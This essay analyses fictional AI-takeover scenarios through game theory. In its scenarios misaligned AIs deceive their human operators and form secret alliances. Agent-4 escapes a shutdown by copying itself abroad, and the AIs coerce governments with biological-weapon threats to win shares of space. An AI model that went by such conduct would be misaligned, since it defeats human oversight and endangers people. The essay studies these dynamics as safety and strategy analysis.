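In late November the two AIs estimated that they had a 10 percent chance of winning together. If they planned to share equally, each would stay loyal as long as its chance of winning alone was below 5 percent. The alliance becomes less stable as it succeeds. If their joint chance rose to 80 percent and one AI had a 50 percent chance of winning alone, that AI could expect 40 percent of everything by staying loyal and 50 percent by betraying its partner. An AI that foresees this has reason to strike earlier, before its partner does.

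One reader asked why Agent-4, which is much smarter than Deep-1, doesn't take control of the merged organisation immediately. Veld answers that people at DeepCent still decide which models run on their computers, and they trust Deep-1 more than an American model, so Deep-1 could probably persuade them to shut Agent-4 down. Both AIs are deceiving these people, who nonetheless help enforce the AIs' agreement. Veld concedes that Deep-1 would still have been wiser to merge in stages, and says the story rushes the merger partly to save space.

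Agent-4 has no such hold over Deep-1. Its main contribution is knowledge, which it cannot take back once Deep-1 has learned it. By the end of October, Deep-1 is nearly as capable as Agent-4, and DeepCent renames it Deep-2. Within a month of the merger, DeepCent freezes its copies of Agent-4, partly because it no longer needs them. Agent-4 survives only because it sends copies of itself to computers in other countries before the freeze is complete.

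The alliance survives too, because both AIs still face an American rival with far more computing power. Agent-4 soon releases its weights publicly and tells dozens of governments that Washington shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, start using it. Agent-4 can now offer Deep-2 influence almost everywhere outside China and the American alliance. Deep-2 has China's trust, so neither AI could easily replace the other.

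### The offer to Elara-3

In October, Washington shuts down Agent-4 after making it and Elara-3 test each other's alignment. In November, the President has most of OpenBrain's computing power sold to Elaris, which has already absorbed NeuroMorph. Elara-3 improves quickly and looks more and more trustworthy.

By December Agent-4 and Deep-2 control a large arsenal of conventional and biological weapons, though they have not broken into any country's nuclear command system. Much of their 10 percent chance of takeover depends on getting humans to fight each other. If they waited, they could gather more weapons, but Elara-3 would outgrow them. DeepCent-2 faces the same timing problem in AI 2027, but here the weaker side has two members and can threaten much more harm.

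On 4 December Iranian drones strike an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn that further American progress in AI could justify a nuclear response. American leaders are tempted to carry on, but Elara-3 advises them to make a deal. It argues that Agent-4 and Deep-2 are behind many of the threats and do not fear retaliation the way human leaders do. The two AIs expect to become irrelevant if the United States keeps its lead, so they have little to lose. They also value control of galaxies so highly that they would risk destruction for a modest chance of it.

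The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further. Agent-4 and Deep-2 conclude that they probably cannot provoke a world war and contact Elara-3 directly. They describe their weapons and say they are willing to use them, but would prefer to settle. They care little about Earth and will leave it to Elara-3 in return for a share of space. The three agree that Deep-2 will get half of space and the other two a quarter each.

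A reader objected that the AIs could not prove they had such weapons without giving up the secrecy that protected the weapons. Fearon describes the same problem with Japan's hidden strength in 1904. Veld replies that without a deal the two AIs would attack at once, so Elara-3 would have little time to use what it had learned. This explains why they can risk revealing the weapons when they make the offer, but it doesn't address the following year, when Elara-3 knows what to look for and the United States is searching for secret laboratories. If the searchers found the existing stockpile, Agent-4 and Deep-2 would lose much of what made the offer worth accepting.

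Elara-3 reports the whole conversation to the White House, which decides that the deal is its only option despite the risks. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell the governments they advise about an arms control treaty for AI and say nothing about space. Everyone knows that Consensus-1 will enforce the treaty, but only the most senior American officials know that it will also enforce the division of space.

Other governments have reason to be suspicious, because the United States is giving up a lead it has just regained. Veld thinks they would sign anyway, because the alternatives are war or a world in which only America has superintelligence, and because every AI they consult is urging them to accept. Decades later, the deal leads to the fall of the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes, which Elara-3 helps to overthrow.

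### A year with most of the chips switched off

Mutual dependence cannot hold this second deal together, because Elara-3 could soon become superintelligent and dispose of the other two AIs. There is also a smaller chance that those two would develop a decisive weapon first. All three want Consensus-1 to prevent both outcomes, but it has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and they estimate that making enough treaty-compliant chips will take nearly a year.

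Until then they rely on measures that an inspector can check visually. At the start of 2028 the signatories switch off about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips. Training a large model requires many chips to exchange data constantly, whereas a trained model can answer users' questions on far fewer. Cutting the cables therefore stops training but leaves some AI services running.

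| Stage in 2028 | How the signatories enforce the treaty | What AI work they allow |
|---|---|---|
| January | Most chips off, fast links cut, inspectors in the data centres | Serving users with existing models |
| Next few months | Tamper-resistant devices that show whether a server is training an AI | The same, with the fast links restored |
| From spring | The first treaty-compliant chips, running Consensus-1 | More services as data centres reopen, but no AI research |
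| End of the year | Consensus-1 on most of the world's AI chips | AI research below a speed limit |

The shutdown mainly restrains the United States, which has most of the computing power, while the surveillance mainly restrains Agent-4. This resembles Fearon's remedy for shifts in power, in which a rising state limits the source of its new strength. The shutdown also reduces the supply of AI to outside users. Before the treaty, they received 13 percent of the world's AI computing power, and even if every chip still running served them, they would have only about three quarters of their former supply. Companies ration access and withdraw their most expensive models, and the economy falls into disorder. Some people want to leave the treaty, but the AIs all advise their governments to stay in.

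A longer shutdown in the real world might hurt more. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of an AI company that uses 19 percent of its computing power to serve customers and 64 percent for research into more capable AI. With only a tenth of its chips running, such a company could serve its customers at about half the previous level. Larsen and Dean would leave the chips on and move most of those used for capabilities research to other uses, including serving customers and safety work. They estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 percent of computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI research rapidly speeds itself up, by about a year. Users would gain computing power. But auditors would have to verify how each company used its chips, and in Veld's story the technology for this is not ready for worldwide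 use when the treaty starts.

Hidden chips are a greater danger in this arrangement than in AI 2027's plan, because the treaty bans AI research in early 2028, which leaves a hidden project with no legal competitor. Intelligence agencies hope to keep undeclared computing power below 5 percent of the world's total, but 5 percent would still be half as much as the treaty leaves running. If progress is proportional to computing power, a project with 5 percent could do in a year what all the world's chips could do in 18 days. That might matter, since in late 2027 the United States falls behind China and recovers its lead in only about a month.

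The declared chips are also a risk, because a government that leaves the treaty can switch them back on. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* makes a similar argument about a deal that the AI Futures Project now recommends to human governments. It argues that if the deal broke down, the race to superintelligence would be much faster and more dangerous than if there had been no deal. Someone who thinks the present race is almost certain to kill everyone loses little by taking that risk, but someone who puts the danger at 10 percent could lose a great deal.

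The recommended deal relies on another kind of mutual dependence to prevent a breakdown. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, make AI research public and enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country could destroy the other's AI computing power, but only if it was willing to lose its own. A government tempted to race would risk losing the chips it needed to do so. These governments would keep the peace because each could ruin the other's plans, whereas Agent-4 and Deep-1 cooperate because each needs the other's help. The threat is more durable than the need for help, which fades as one partner learns what the other knows. The threat would fail if one country found a way to protect its chips.

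### Why Consensus-1 came back

Veld did not set out to repeat AI 2027's ending, but returned to a secret bargain between AIs after two other drafts ran into problems. One had no Consensus-1, and in the other Consensus-1 enforced a treaty that served many nations' interests. Veld was unsure whether this choice reflected something real about such conflicts or only a lack of imagination.

The repetition is only weak evidence that rival AIs would choose this solution, because Veld took the idea of Consensus-1 from AI 2027, and Kokotajlo and Lifland were heavily involved in choosing what happens in the new story. The repetition does suggest that the idea does not require only two rivals or a Chinese misaligned AI. In both scenarios, the AIs also have to design Consensus-1 correctly. At the end of 2028, Agent-4 and Deep-2 are fairly sure, but not certain, that they have built the division of space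 into Consensus-1's goals.

In comments published with the scenario, Kokotajlo says a flaw in AI 2027 is that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when humans decide to shut it down. He also had not thought carefully about how two misaligned AIs might cooperate if China stole one and gave it to the other to study. This may partly explain why the race ending of AI 2027 describes its own pact between misaligned AIs in a single sentence.

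Some readers doubted that dividing the universe would mean anything. One argued that ownership becomes a strange concept at this scale, because today's ways of acquiring computing power or sabotaging a competitor would probably not survive a few more doublings. The same reader asked when control of resources would pass from companies to the AIs themselves. Another replied that owning something means being able to direct its use and deter others from taking it, and that Consensus-1 could guarantee this for each party. On this view, control passes to the AIs once enough military forces are loyal to them to stop anyone else from taking the resources. This definition is clear, but it makes each share depend entirely on Consensus-1 remaining stronger than all three owners, even in parts of space that they reach first.

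Veld finds it just as plausible that the deal collapses during 2028, in which case Agent-4 and Deep-2 would try to take over and a world war would follow. Veld chose the version in which the deal holds largely because it was easier to model. Kokotajlo finds the move from crisis to treaty a little too fast and too optimistic, though similar things happen quite often in the project's tabletop exercises. The United States might instead have refused to negotiate, kept racing and won.

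## How relative power sets each side's share

The AIs in these bargains divide the resources of space, but their shares do not simply follow their strength.

| Bargain | Stronger side | Division of space |
|---|---|---|
| Race ending, 2029 | Agent-5 | Not stated, though the final "utopia" represents both AIs |
| Slowdown ending, 2028 | Safer-4 | Most to Safer-4 and the rest to DeepCent-2, which gets a few percent more for giving up the Chinese government |
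| 2026 scenario | Elara-3 | 50% to Deep-2, 25% to Agent-4, 25% to Elara-3 |

In the slowdown ending, Safer-4 gets more because it and its American partners are more powerful. According to a note in AI 2027, the exact split comes from a process that "resembles a game-theoretic calculation", but AI 2027 does not specify which calculation. The best-known candidate is a rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950.

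### Sharing what a war would destroy

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked how much two rational people should each expect to get from a deal. Each side's gain is the difference between what the deal gives it and its disagreement point. Nash's rule picks the deal that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible:

(*u*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>A</sub>)(*u*<sub>B</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>),

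where *u* is a side's utility from the deal and *d* is its disagreement point.

Nash derived the rule from four conditions. No other deal may be better for both sides, two sides in identical positions must get the same, the units used to measure utility must not matter, and removing deals the sides would not have chosen must not change the result. The proof starts by rescaling the utilities so that the deal with the largest product of gains gives each side a gain of 1. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because some mix of that deal and the first would have a larger product. If every deal with a total of up to 2 were available, the two sides would be in identical positions and would get 1 each. Removing the deals that are not available leaves that result unchanged.

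Suppose A would win a war against B with probability 0.8, and the war would destroy a fifth of the prize. Fighting is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to A and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to B. A deal saves the 0.20 that war would destroy. If both sides value resources linearly, the product of their gains over fighting is largest when they split this saving equally, so A gets 0.74 and B gets 0.26.

| What A cares about | A's share | B's share |
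|---|---|---|
| Resources only | 74% | 26% |
| Resources, and deaths in a war as a loss worth 0.10 | 69% | 31% |
| Resources, with square-root utility | 67% | 33% |

If A counts the deaths, fighting is worth only 0.54 to it, and there is 0.30 to share. If A is risk-averse, with square-root utility, fighting is worth only as much to it as a guaranteed share of 0.51. In both cases A is as strong as before, but it gets less because it has more reason to avoid a fight.

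Risk aversion generally reduces a bargainer's share. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, notes that under Nash's rule a bargainer does better as its opponent becomes more risk-averse. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, gets a similar result from a model in which each side chooses how tough to be, and greater toughness makes breakdown more likely.

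When both sides have linear values and care only about resources, A's share is

1/2 + (1 − *c*)(*p* − 1/2),

where *p* is A's chance of winning and *c* is the fraction of the prize that war would destroy. If war destroyed nothing, the shares would match the chances of victory. If it destroyed everything, the sides would split the prize equally, however strong A was. A war on Earth would leave the galaxies intact, so for these bargains *c* is better read as the chance that neither side survives to use them. Nuclear weapons therefore improve China's terms even if they could never win it the war.

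If OpenBrain's fivefold lead in computing power gives Safer-4 a five in six chance of winning in the slowdown ending, DeepCent-2 should get 17 percent of space when *c* is zero, 23 percent when it is 0.2 and 33 percent when it is 0.5. All three shares fit the story, in which Safer-4 gets "most" of the resources.

### Why Elara-3 gets only a quarter

The 2026 scenario is harder to explain. Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of takeover at 10 percent, so if war had no other downside, Nash's rule would give Elara-3 90 percent of space. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the two AIs ask for more than is "fair". They can because Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and is as risk-averse as the humans it represents, while Agent-4 and Deep-2 are closer to risk-neutral.

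In the example above, these reasons moved A's share in the right direction, but by only 5 to 7 percentage points. With linear values, Elara-3's share falls from 90 to 25 percent only if it counts the harm of a war as 1.3 times the value of all of space.

This is less strange if Elara-3's humans care mainly about Earth. Let Earth at peace be worth 1 to them and the whole of space be worth *k*. Suppose that winning a war would still cost them a fifth of Earth's value, and that losing it would leave them nothing. Fighting is then worth 0.9(0.8 + *k*), and a deal that gives them a share *x* of space is worth 1 + *kx*. Treating Agent-4 and Deep-2 as one bargainer, Nash's rule gives these shares:

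| Value of all space, if Earth is worth 1 | Elara-3's share |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 76% |
| 10 | 89% |

Elara-3 gets a quarter when *k* is about 0.22. A present-day government might well value distant galaxies that little, but the scenario's summary describes the loss as "three-fourths" of humanity's potential. Anyone who agrees with that description should think Elara-3 gave up far too much.

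Agent-4 and Deep-2 do slightly better as two parties than as one. If each has its own veto, the three AIs split the gain three ways, and Elara-3 gets a third of it instead of half. A quarter of space is then the right share for Elara-3 when *k* is about 0.29.

Veld explains the 2:1 split between the allies by Deep-2's greater computing power and its influence in Beijing, which is much stronger than Agent-4's influence over any of its host governments. Under Nash's rule, the shares of two bargainers with linear values differ by as much as their disagreement points. Deep-2 gets 25 points more than Agent-4, but their chances of winning a war add up to only 10 percent, so those chances can explain a gap of at most 10 points. The rule can produce this split only if Deep-2 could have made a separate deal with Elara-3. Otherwise the AIs must be using something like the weighted version that Kıbrıs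 describes, which can give one side more bargaining power and a larger share even when both are in identical positions, and the weights would then need explaining.

### The price of a government

Bargainers who want different things can both gain by trading. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack own nine objects between them and have no money. Jack's pen is worth 10 to Bill but 1 to Jack. Under the rule, Jack gives Bill the pen, a toy and a knife for a book, a whip, a ball and a bat. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Bill values the ball more than Jack does, but gives it up as part of the trade.

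In the slowdown ending, the AIs can bargain with shares of space. DeepCent-2 hardly cares what happens on Earth, so the smallest share it should accept for helping overthrow the Chinese government is one that just offsets its own risk. Suppose it expects to get 20 percent of space, and helping with the coup adds a 2 percent chance that it loses everything. It then needs about an extra 0.4 percent of space to make up for the risk. The most the Americans should offer is the share that the overthrow is worth to them. If both sides know these limits and value space linearly, Nash's rule sets the extra share halfway between them.

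| Most that the Americans would pay | Possible prices | Price under Nash's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of space | 0.4–1% | 0.7% |
| 6% | 0.4–6% | 3.2% |
| 20% | 0.4–20% | 10.2% |

The "extra few percent" in the story therefore suggests that the overthrow is worth about twice that to the Americans. The most they should concede also depends on their alternatives. If Safer-4 could overthrow the Chinese government by itself a few years later, they should concede no more than the value of the time and risk that DeepCent-2 saves them.

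DeepCent-2 bargains poorly when it tells Safer-4 that it would sell out the Chinese population "for a song", because this reveals how little it would accept before it has learned the most the Americans would offer. It also lets Safer-4 do almost anything with the rest of Earth, apparently without asking for anything in return.

The Americans may also be giving up too much. Safer-4 tells DeepCent-2 that its American masters are "as yet not ambitious enough" to want the colonies it will one day help them build. People who do not yet want space will give it up for little in return. Three percent of the Milky Way alone is at least three billion stars, and the Americans' descendants might think that was too much to trade for one government.

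### Rival ideas of a fair split

Nash's rule can make a side worse off when its opportunities improve. Suppose two AIs could each gain at most 1, and the best even deal gives them 0.75 each. A discovery then improves what the second AI could get at almost every level of the first AI's gain. One new deal gives the first AI 1 and the second 0.7. Nash's rule switches to that deal because 1 × 0.7 is more than 0.75 × 0.75. The second AI's gain falls from 0.75 to 0.7, even though the discovery only widened its options.

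Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of conditions leads to a rule that gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. Under this rule, both AIs in the example would get about 0.77 after the discovery. *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* explains that no rule that meets the other standard conditions can both ignore removed options, as Nash's does, and guarantee that a side never loses from this kind of improvement.

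Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's give the same split if both sides have linear values. In the war example with a risk-averse A, they differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. They differ more if neither side gets anything without a deal. In that case, if one side has square-root utility and the other has linear values, Nash's rule gives the risk-averse side 33 percent and Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives it 38. If each side insists on the rule that gives it more, their demands add up to 105 percent.

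Other principles differ more. Gatlen Culp's lottery between Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 gives them chances in the same ratio as their chances of winning a war, so Agent-5 has an 80 percent chance of getting everything. With the same figures, Nash's rule gives it 65 percent.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) warns that two AIs trained separately may learn incompatible principles for choosing among deals that benefit both. It proposes policies that can adapt to more than one such principle. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) suggests that Nash's rule could serve as a Schelling point, an answer people choose without discussion because they expect others to choose it too. DeepCent-2 and Safer-4 both descend from Agent-2, which may help them find a Schelling point. But an AI that would do better under another rule still has a reason to argue for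 that rule.

### Bluffs and threats

Nash assumed that the two sides were equally skilled and knew each other's preferences exactly, but two rival AIs would each have reason to hide information. In the example where war destroys a fifth of the prize, an AI that overstates its chance of victory by 10 percentage points, and is believed, gains an extra 8% of space.

If an AI can prove how strong it is, staying silent may reveal that it is weak. The strongest type of AI has good reason to prove its strength. An AI that stays silent must then be weaker, so the next strongest type also does better to prove its strength, and so on down to the weakest. Clifton points out in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that this reasoning fails when proving strength also reveals a secret, such as how a weapon works. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence.) The AIs could instead let copies of themselves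 inspect each other and report back only what the bargain requires. Or one could reveal its secret after the other had bound itself not to exploit it.

Nash also assumed that neither side could hurt the other without its consent, which rules out war. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to bargainers who can make threats. Each side first chooses what it will do if the talks fail, and those threats become the disagreement point. With linear values, A's share is

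(1 + *d*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>) / 2.

A threat therefore improves a side's terms if carrying it out would hurt the other side more than itself. Each extra point of harm to the rival gains the threatening side half a point of the prize.

Biological weapons fit this description well. Elara-3 cares about the people they would kill, whereas Agent-4 and Deep-2 do not. In the worked example, counting deaths as a loss of 0.10 cost A 5 points, and B would have gained those points by building the weapons that made the loss possible. In November 2027, Agent-4 deliberately picks a strategy that improves both its chance of takeover and its position in any later talks. Elara-3 has no equivalent threat to make, because Agent-4 has no population to lose and its copies are all over the world. (Whether an aligned AI ought to give in to such threats is a separate question.)

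### The race to commit first

Nash's rule gives the split that two equally skilled bargainers should reach, but either side might do better by refusing to bargain. Agent-4 and Deep-2 should accept any share of space above 10 percent rather than fight, so if Elara-3 could commit to offering 11 percent and nothing more, they would do best to take it. Agent-4 and Deep-2 could just as well commit first to rejecting anything below 75 percent.

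*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) described this danger six years before AI 2027 was published. It concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore who behaved badly in the past. Kokotajlo calls them "bullies" because they threaten anyone who might give in, and "cowards" because they give in to threats they believe. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins because the other has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

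The bargain depends on which AI learns of the other's commitment before making its own, not on which acts first. An AI that studies its rival carefully may discover a commitment that it has to accommodate. Each therefore has a reason to commit before thinking the matter through, although both would be better off if they thought longer.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies. One counts any demand above what Nash's rule allows as bullying, while the other uses Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule. When they meet years later, they are locked into all-out war. On the figures above, they could be fighting over 5 percent of the prize.

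People rarely carry out threats on this scale, but Kokotajlo doubts that this is very reassuring. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and nothing terrible happened because she couldn't make herself do it. An AI, though, could make a devastating commitment by changing its code. It might also be harder to retaliate against and have no reputation to protect. Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races are a big problem, and he hopes that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would recognize the danger in them.

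*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that superintelligences could avoid the trap, but its author soon reported a possibly fatal flaw in the argument. The author still thinks the proposal could keep a small overlap between two demands from causing a disaster. That would cover the 5 percent case, but not two AIs that had each committed to taking three quarters.

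*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) warns that AIs able to make credible commitments might lock in incompatible demands. Two separate successors, each with fixed orders from its designer, could do that. Consensus-1, the jointly designed successor, avoids this problem because it has a single set of terms. But the AIs have to agree on those terms before they can build it, and either could commit to a demand during the talks.

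Clifton suggests layers of conditional commitments as a safeguard. An AI would commit to a demand, but also to a second round of bargaining if the first demands proved incompatible. Two AIs whose demands added up to 105 percent of space could then divide the disputed 5 percent by a procedure both had accepted in advance.

### When capable AIs would still fight

Clifton's essay is part of *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022), a series on preventing wars between advanced AIs. It builds on Fearon's reasons why states fight, keeping private information and the inability to commit, and adding miscoordination, which includes incompatible commitments. Very capable AIs might solve the first two problems by inspecting each other's copies and building a successor bound to a treaty. This would not solve miscoordination, because an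 AI may have to commit before it knows what others have committed to.

Even the first two could remain for a while. Designing a more transparent successor takes time, and an AI that stops to do it may fall behind. An AI may also be able to start a destructive war before it can build a trustworthy successor. DeepCent-2 could face both problems in early 2028. Much later, a civilisation's willingness to fight might depend on so many details that a rival could learn it only by running simulations that take a lot of computing power.

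Partial progress can make things worse. If AIs get better at making their threats believable, they may make more of them, and some will have to carry them out.

Some AIs might also want to fight. An AI whose training rewards it for beating others, rather than for doing well, may learn to accept a loss to hurt a rival. An unforgiving AI might prefer endless punishment to a settlement it disliked. Clifton thinks an AI would probably see some downside to war, but milder versions of these preferences would still leave fewer deals that both sides prefer to war.

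One proposal for making failed negotiations less harmful is for developers to give an AI a "surrogate goal". The AI would respond to a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, exactly as it would to a threat against what its overseers really value. If bargaining then failed and the other side carried out the threat, nobody would get hurt. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have to accept this substitute for their weapons, and might refuse if they still hoped to use the weapons to take over.

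### Why the side that is pulling ahead would settle

A side whose lead is growing should get better terms by waiting. In the first worked example, if A's chance of victory rose from 0.8 to 0.95 within a year and the two sides settled then instead of now, A's share under Nash's rule would rise from 74 to 86 percent.

But B can make the same calculation. It will get 14 percent if it waits and can expect 16 if it fights now, so it should attack unless A settles at once. This is Fearon's problem of shifting power. A would get only 64 percent from a war now, so its best option is to accept 74 percent today.

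The result depends on how fast A is gaining. If A's chance of victory were going to rise only to 90 percent, B would expect an 18 percent share by waiting and would have no reason to attack. A could then safely delay and end up with 82 percent. If A's chance were going to rise above 92.5 percent, B would do better to attack than to wait. So a side that is pulling ahead can safely delay while its gains are modest, but has to settle when its rival can see that waiting would cause the rival to lose almost everything.

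This may help explain why the President turns down a deal in February 2028, when China might still hope to keep up, but accepts a treaty in July, when DeepCent-2 can see that waiting will leave it with very little.

The same reasoning makes the threat in the 2026 scenario believable, because Agent-4 and Deep-2 would lose their 10 percent chance of victory by waiting. Elara-3 has to offer them something, but slightly more than 10 percent of space would have been enough to make peace better for them than war.

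Elara-3 could also have refused and fought. With the values used earlier, where winning a war reduces Earth's value by a fifth, fighting gives 0.9(0.8 + *k*) and accepting a quarter of space gives 1 + 0.25*k*. Fighting is better if *k* is above about 0.43. An American government that valued all of space at least half as much as Earth should have rejected the deal, unless it thought the chance of losing was well above 10 percent.

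## Whether an aligned AI should keep a bargain with a misaligned one

In July 2028 of AI 2027's slowdown ending, Safer-4 promises part of space to DeepCent-2, which has just offered to betray its own government. Safer-4 is meant to serve its American overseers, but the promise gives away space that their descendants would otherwise have. Consensus-1 puts the treaty above any future orders or retraining, so nobody can withdraw the promise once Consensus-1 runs on enough chips.

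Whether to make the deal is a separate question from whether to keep it if a way out appeared, and from who has the right to make it. A hostage may be right to promise a ransom and still wonder, once free, whether to pay it. A deal can also be wise even if the people who made it had no right to.

America could still win a war against China until it has replaced about 40 percent of its chips, so for some months the White House could take DeepCent-2's help and then refuse to keep its side of the deal. Years later, someone might find a flaw in Consensus-1.

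### Paying for peace and paying for a coup

DeepCent-2 gets one share of space for keeping the peace and an extra few percent for the coup. The case for giving it the first share is strong, because a war could kill billions of people and America might lose. The case for the extra few percent is weaker, since Safer-4 could have made peace without offering it. The best defence of the extra share is that the coup is bloodless and leads to elections.

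The Americans are also overthrowing a government they have just signed a treaty with. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state can get out of a treaty if another party obtained its consent by fraud or by corrupting its representative. DeepCent-2 does a diplomat's job, though it isn't a diplomat, and the Americans reward it for betraying the side it negotiates for. China would have a good argument on both grounds.

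Courts generally refuse to enforce payment for a crime, so someone hired to burn down a house cannot sue for the fee. Similarly, if the coup is wrong, the Americans may owe DeepCent-2 its share for keeping the peace but not the extra few percent for helping with the coup, even though Consensus-1 would enforce both.

### The hitchhiker who reaches town

The main argument for keeping the deal is that only agents known to keep their word get offers like this. Parfit's hitchhiker, for instance, gets a lift only if the driver predicts payment. Suppose the rescue is worth *V* to the traveller, the price is *P*, and the driver predicts correctly with probability *a*. A traveller who would pay can expect *a*(*V* − *P*), and one who would not can expect (1 − *a*)*V*. It is better to be someone who pays when

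*a* > *V* / (2*V* − *P*).

| Price, as a share of what the rescue is worth | How often the driver must predict correctly |
|---|---|
| 1% | 50.3% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 75% | 80% |

If the price is low, the driver needs to predict whether the traveller will pay only slightly better than a coin toss would. Safer-4 is in the traveller's position, because DeepCent-2 gives up its chips and its hold on China long before anyone settles the galaxies. However, DeepCent-2 is the weaker AI and may find Safer-4 hard to predict.

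A traveller who has reached town is safe whether or not they pay. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it can be rational to make yourself into someone who will pay, even though paying is irrational. David Gauthier argued instead in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that if it is rational to become someone who keeps agreements, it is rational to keep them.

Gauthier compared two kinds of people. "Straightforward maximisers" break an agreement whenever that benefits them. "Constrained maximisers" keep reasonably fair agreements with anyone they expect to do the same. In Gauthier's example, cheating a cooperative partner is worth 1, cooperating together 2/3, not cooperating 1/3 and being cheated 0. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other, *q* the chance that one of them mistakes a cheat for one of their own, and *r* their share of the population.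 Being constrained is better when

*p*/*q* > (1 + *r*)/*r*.

If half the population is constrained, they must be more than three times as likely to recognise each other as to be fooled.

Gauthier's argument may not protect DeepCent-2, because a constrained maximiser owes nothing to a partner who would cheat, and DeepCent-2 has just betrayed a government that trusted it. But DeepCent-2 never made a bargain with Beijing, which built it to serve and offered it nothing in return. The betrayal shows that DeepCent-2 is disloyal, but it is weaker evidence of whether DeepCent-2 would keep an agreement it had chosen to make.

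Parfit's distinction between becoming someone who pays and actually paying matters less for an AI. Its developers choose in training what kind of agent it will be, and every copy then acts accordingly. If they train it to break promises whenever that is profitable, they should expect other AIs to find out and ask for more security. In practice, OpenBrain must choose a policy for Safer-4, and the hitchhiker calculation usually favours keeping promises.

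Reputation adds less to the case for keeping the bargain than one might expect. A merchant who cheats loses later customers, but once Consensus-1 has no rival, the Americans may never again need to bargain with an equal. They might still want later AIs, or civilisations elsewhere, to trust their promises.

Thomas Hobbes gave a reason to keep a bargain that does not depend on wanting future customers. He argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that a captive who promises an enemy a ransom must pay it because he received his life in return. Likewise, a weak prince who makes a bad peace out of fear must keep it unless a new and just cause for fear arises. If fear cancelled such promises, few wars could end by agreement. By contrast, the modern Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids a treaty that a state obtained by unlawfully threatening force. Hobbes also allowed civil law to release someone from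 a promise made to a robber, but the two AIs have no shared law until they build Consensus-1.

### Pirates, threats and terrible uses

Cicero took the opposite view in *On Duties* (44 BC), arguing that someone who swears to pay pirates a ransom and then does not pay commits no perjury, because a pirate is the common enemy of everyone and is owed no good faith. But he praised Regulus, a Roman general who had sworn to his Carthaginian captors that he would return from Rome, and who went back and was tortured to death. Cicero held that this oath was binding because Carthage was a lawful enemy and the laws of war applied to both sides. DeepCent-2 looks more like the pirate, since it recognises no law.

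But Cicero's rule is bad for captives, because pirates who know that nobody will pay have no reason to let anyone go. Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), imagined a kidnapper who would like to free his victim but fears that the victim will identify him. The victim's best hope is to find a way to make a promise of silence binding. Consensus-1 makes promises binding for both AIs. It also gives them a shared law, which makes DeepCent-2's position more like Carthage's.

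A more worrying objection is that keeping the promise rewards threats. In the 2026 scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 get three quarters of space largely because they are willing to use biological weapons. If they receive it, other AIs have a reason to build weapons too. This is a good reason to refuse the bargain at the start, but a poor one for cheating later. If Elara-3 agreed, waited until its opponents had disarmed, and then kept everything, the next AI with such weapons would learn to use them rather than settle.

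The strongest reason for breaking the promise is that DeepCent-2 might do something terrible with its share. It wants to pursue research tasks forever, and if that research used digital minds that could suffer, even a few percent of space could contain more misery than all of human history. For a similar reason, Cicero thought that a man should break a promise to return a sword if its owner had since gone mad.

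The treaty could deal with much of this danger in advance. DeepCent-2 has no interest in suffering for its own sake, so it might lose little from a ban on creating minds that suffer. If the ban made its research 5 percent less productive, raising its share of space from 20 to about 21 percent would make up the loss. Consensus-1 could enforce the ban along with the rest of the treaty. The timing makes this difficult, because *AI 2027* lists welfare standards for digital minds among the collective decisions that people still face in 2029, a year after the two AIs have divided space.

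No such clause would work with an AI that wanted others to suffer. Forethought's *Project Ideas* warns about AIs that would try to frustrate others' preferences, and cites human sadism as a precedent. Safer-4 should not give such an AI any share it could use for cruelty, and it should say so before the other side gives anything up.

### The people nobody asked

In March 2028, the Oversight Committee asks Safer-3 whether its AI could balance everyone's interests equally. The members disagree about whether "everyone" means all humans or only Americans, and about whether they need safeguards against their own ambition. They mostly avoid the question because other matters are more pressing. Four months later, the White House approves a deal that permanently settles part of it.

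The Chinese population has the strongest complaint, because it never had a chance to refuse a world government under American control. It does gain peace, and many people would give up distant galaxies for that.

Americans do not know what their government has promised. The US Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds majority, but it has not seen the terms. The White House could reply that publishing them would have exposed DeepCent-2 and perhaps started a war. That would justify secrecy only until the coup, after which the government could publish the deal and hold a vote, though the vote could no longer change anything.

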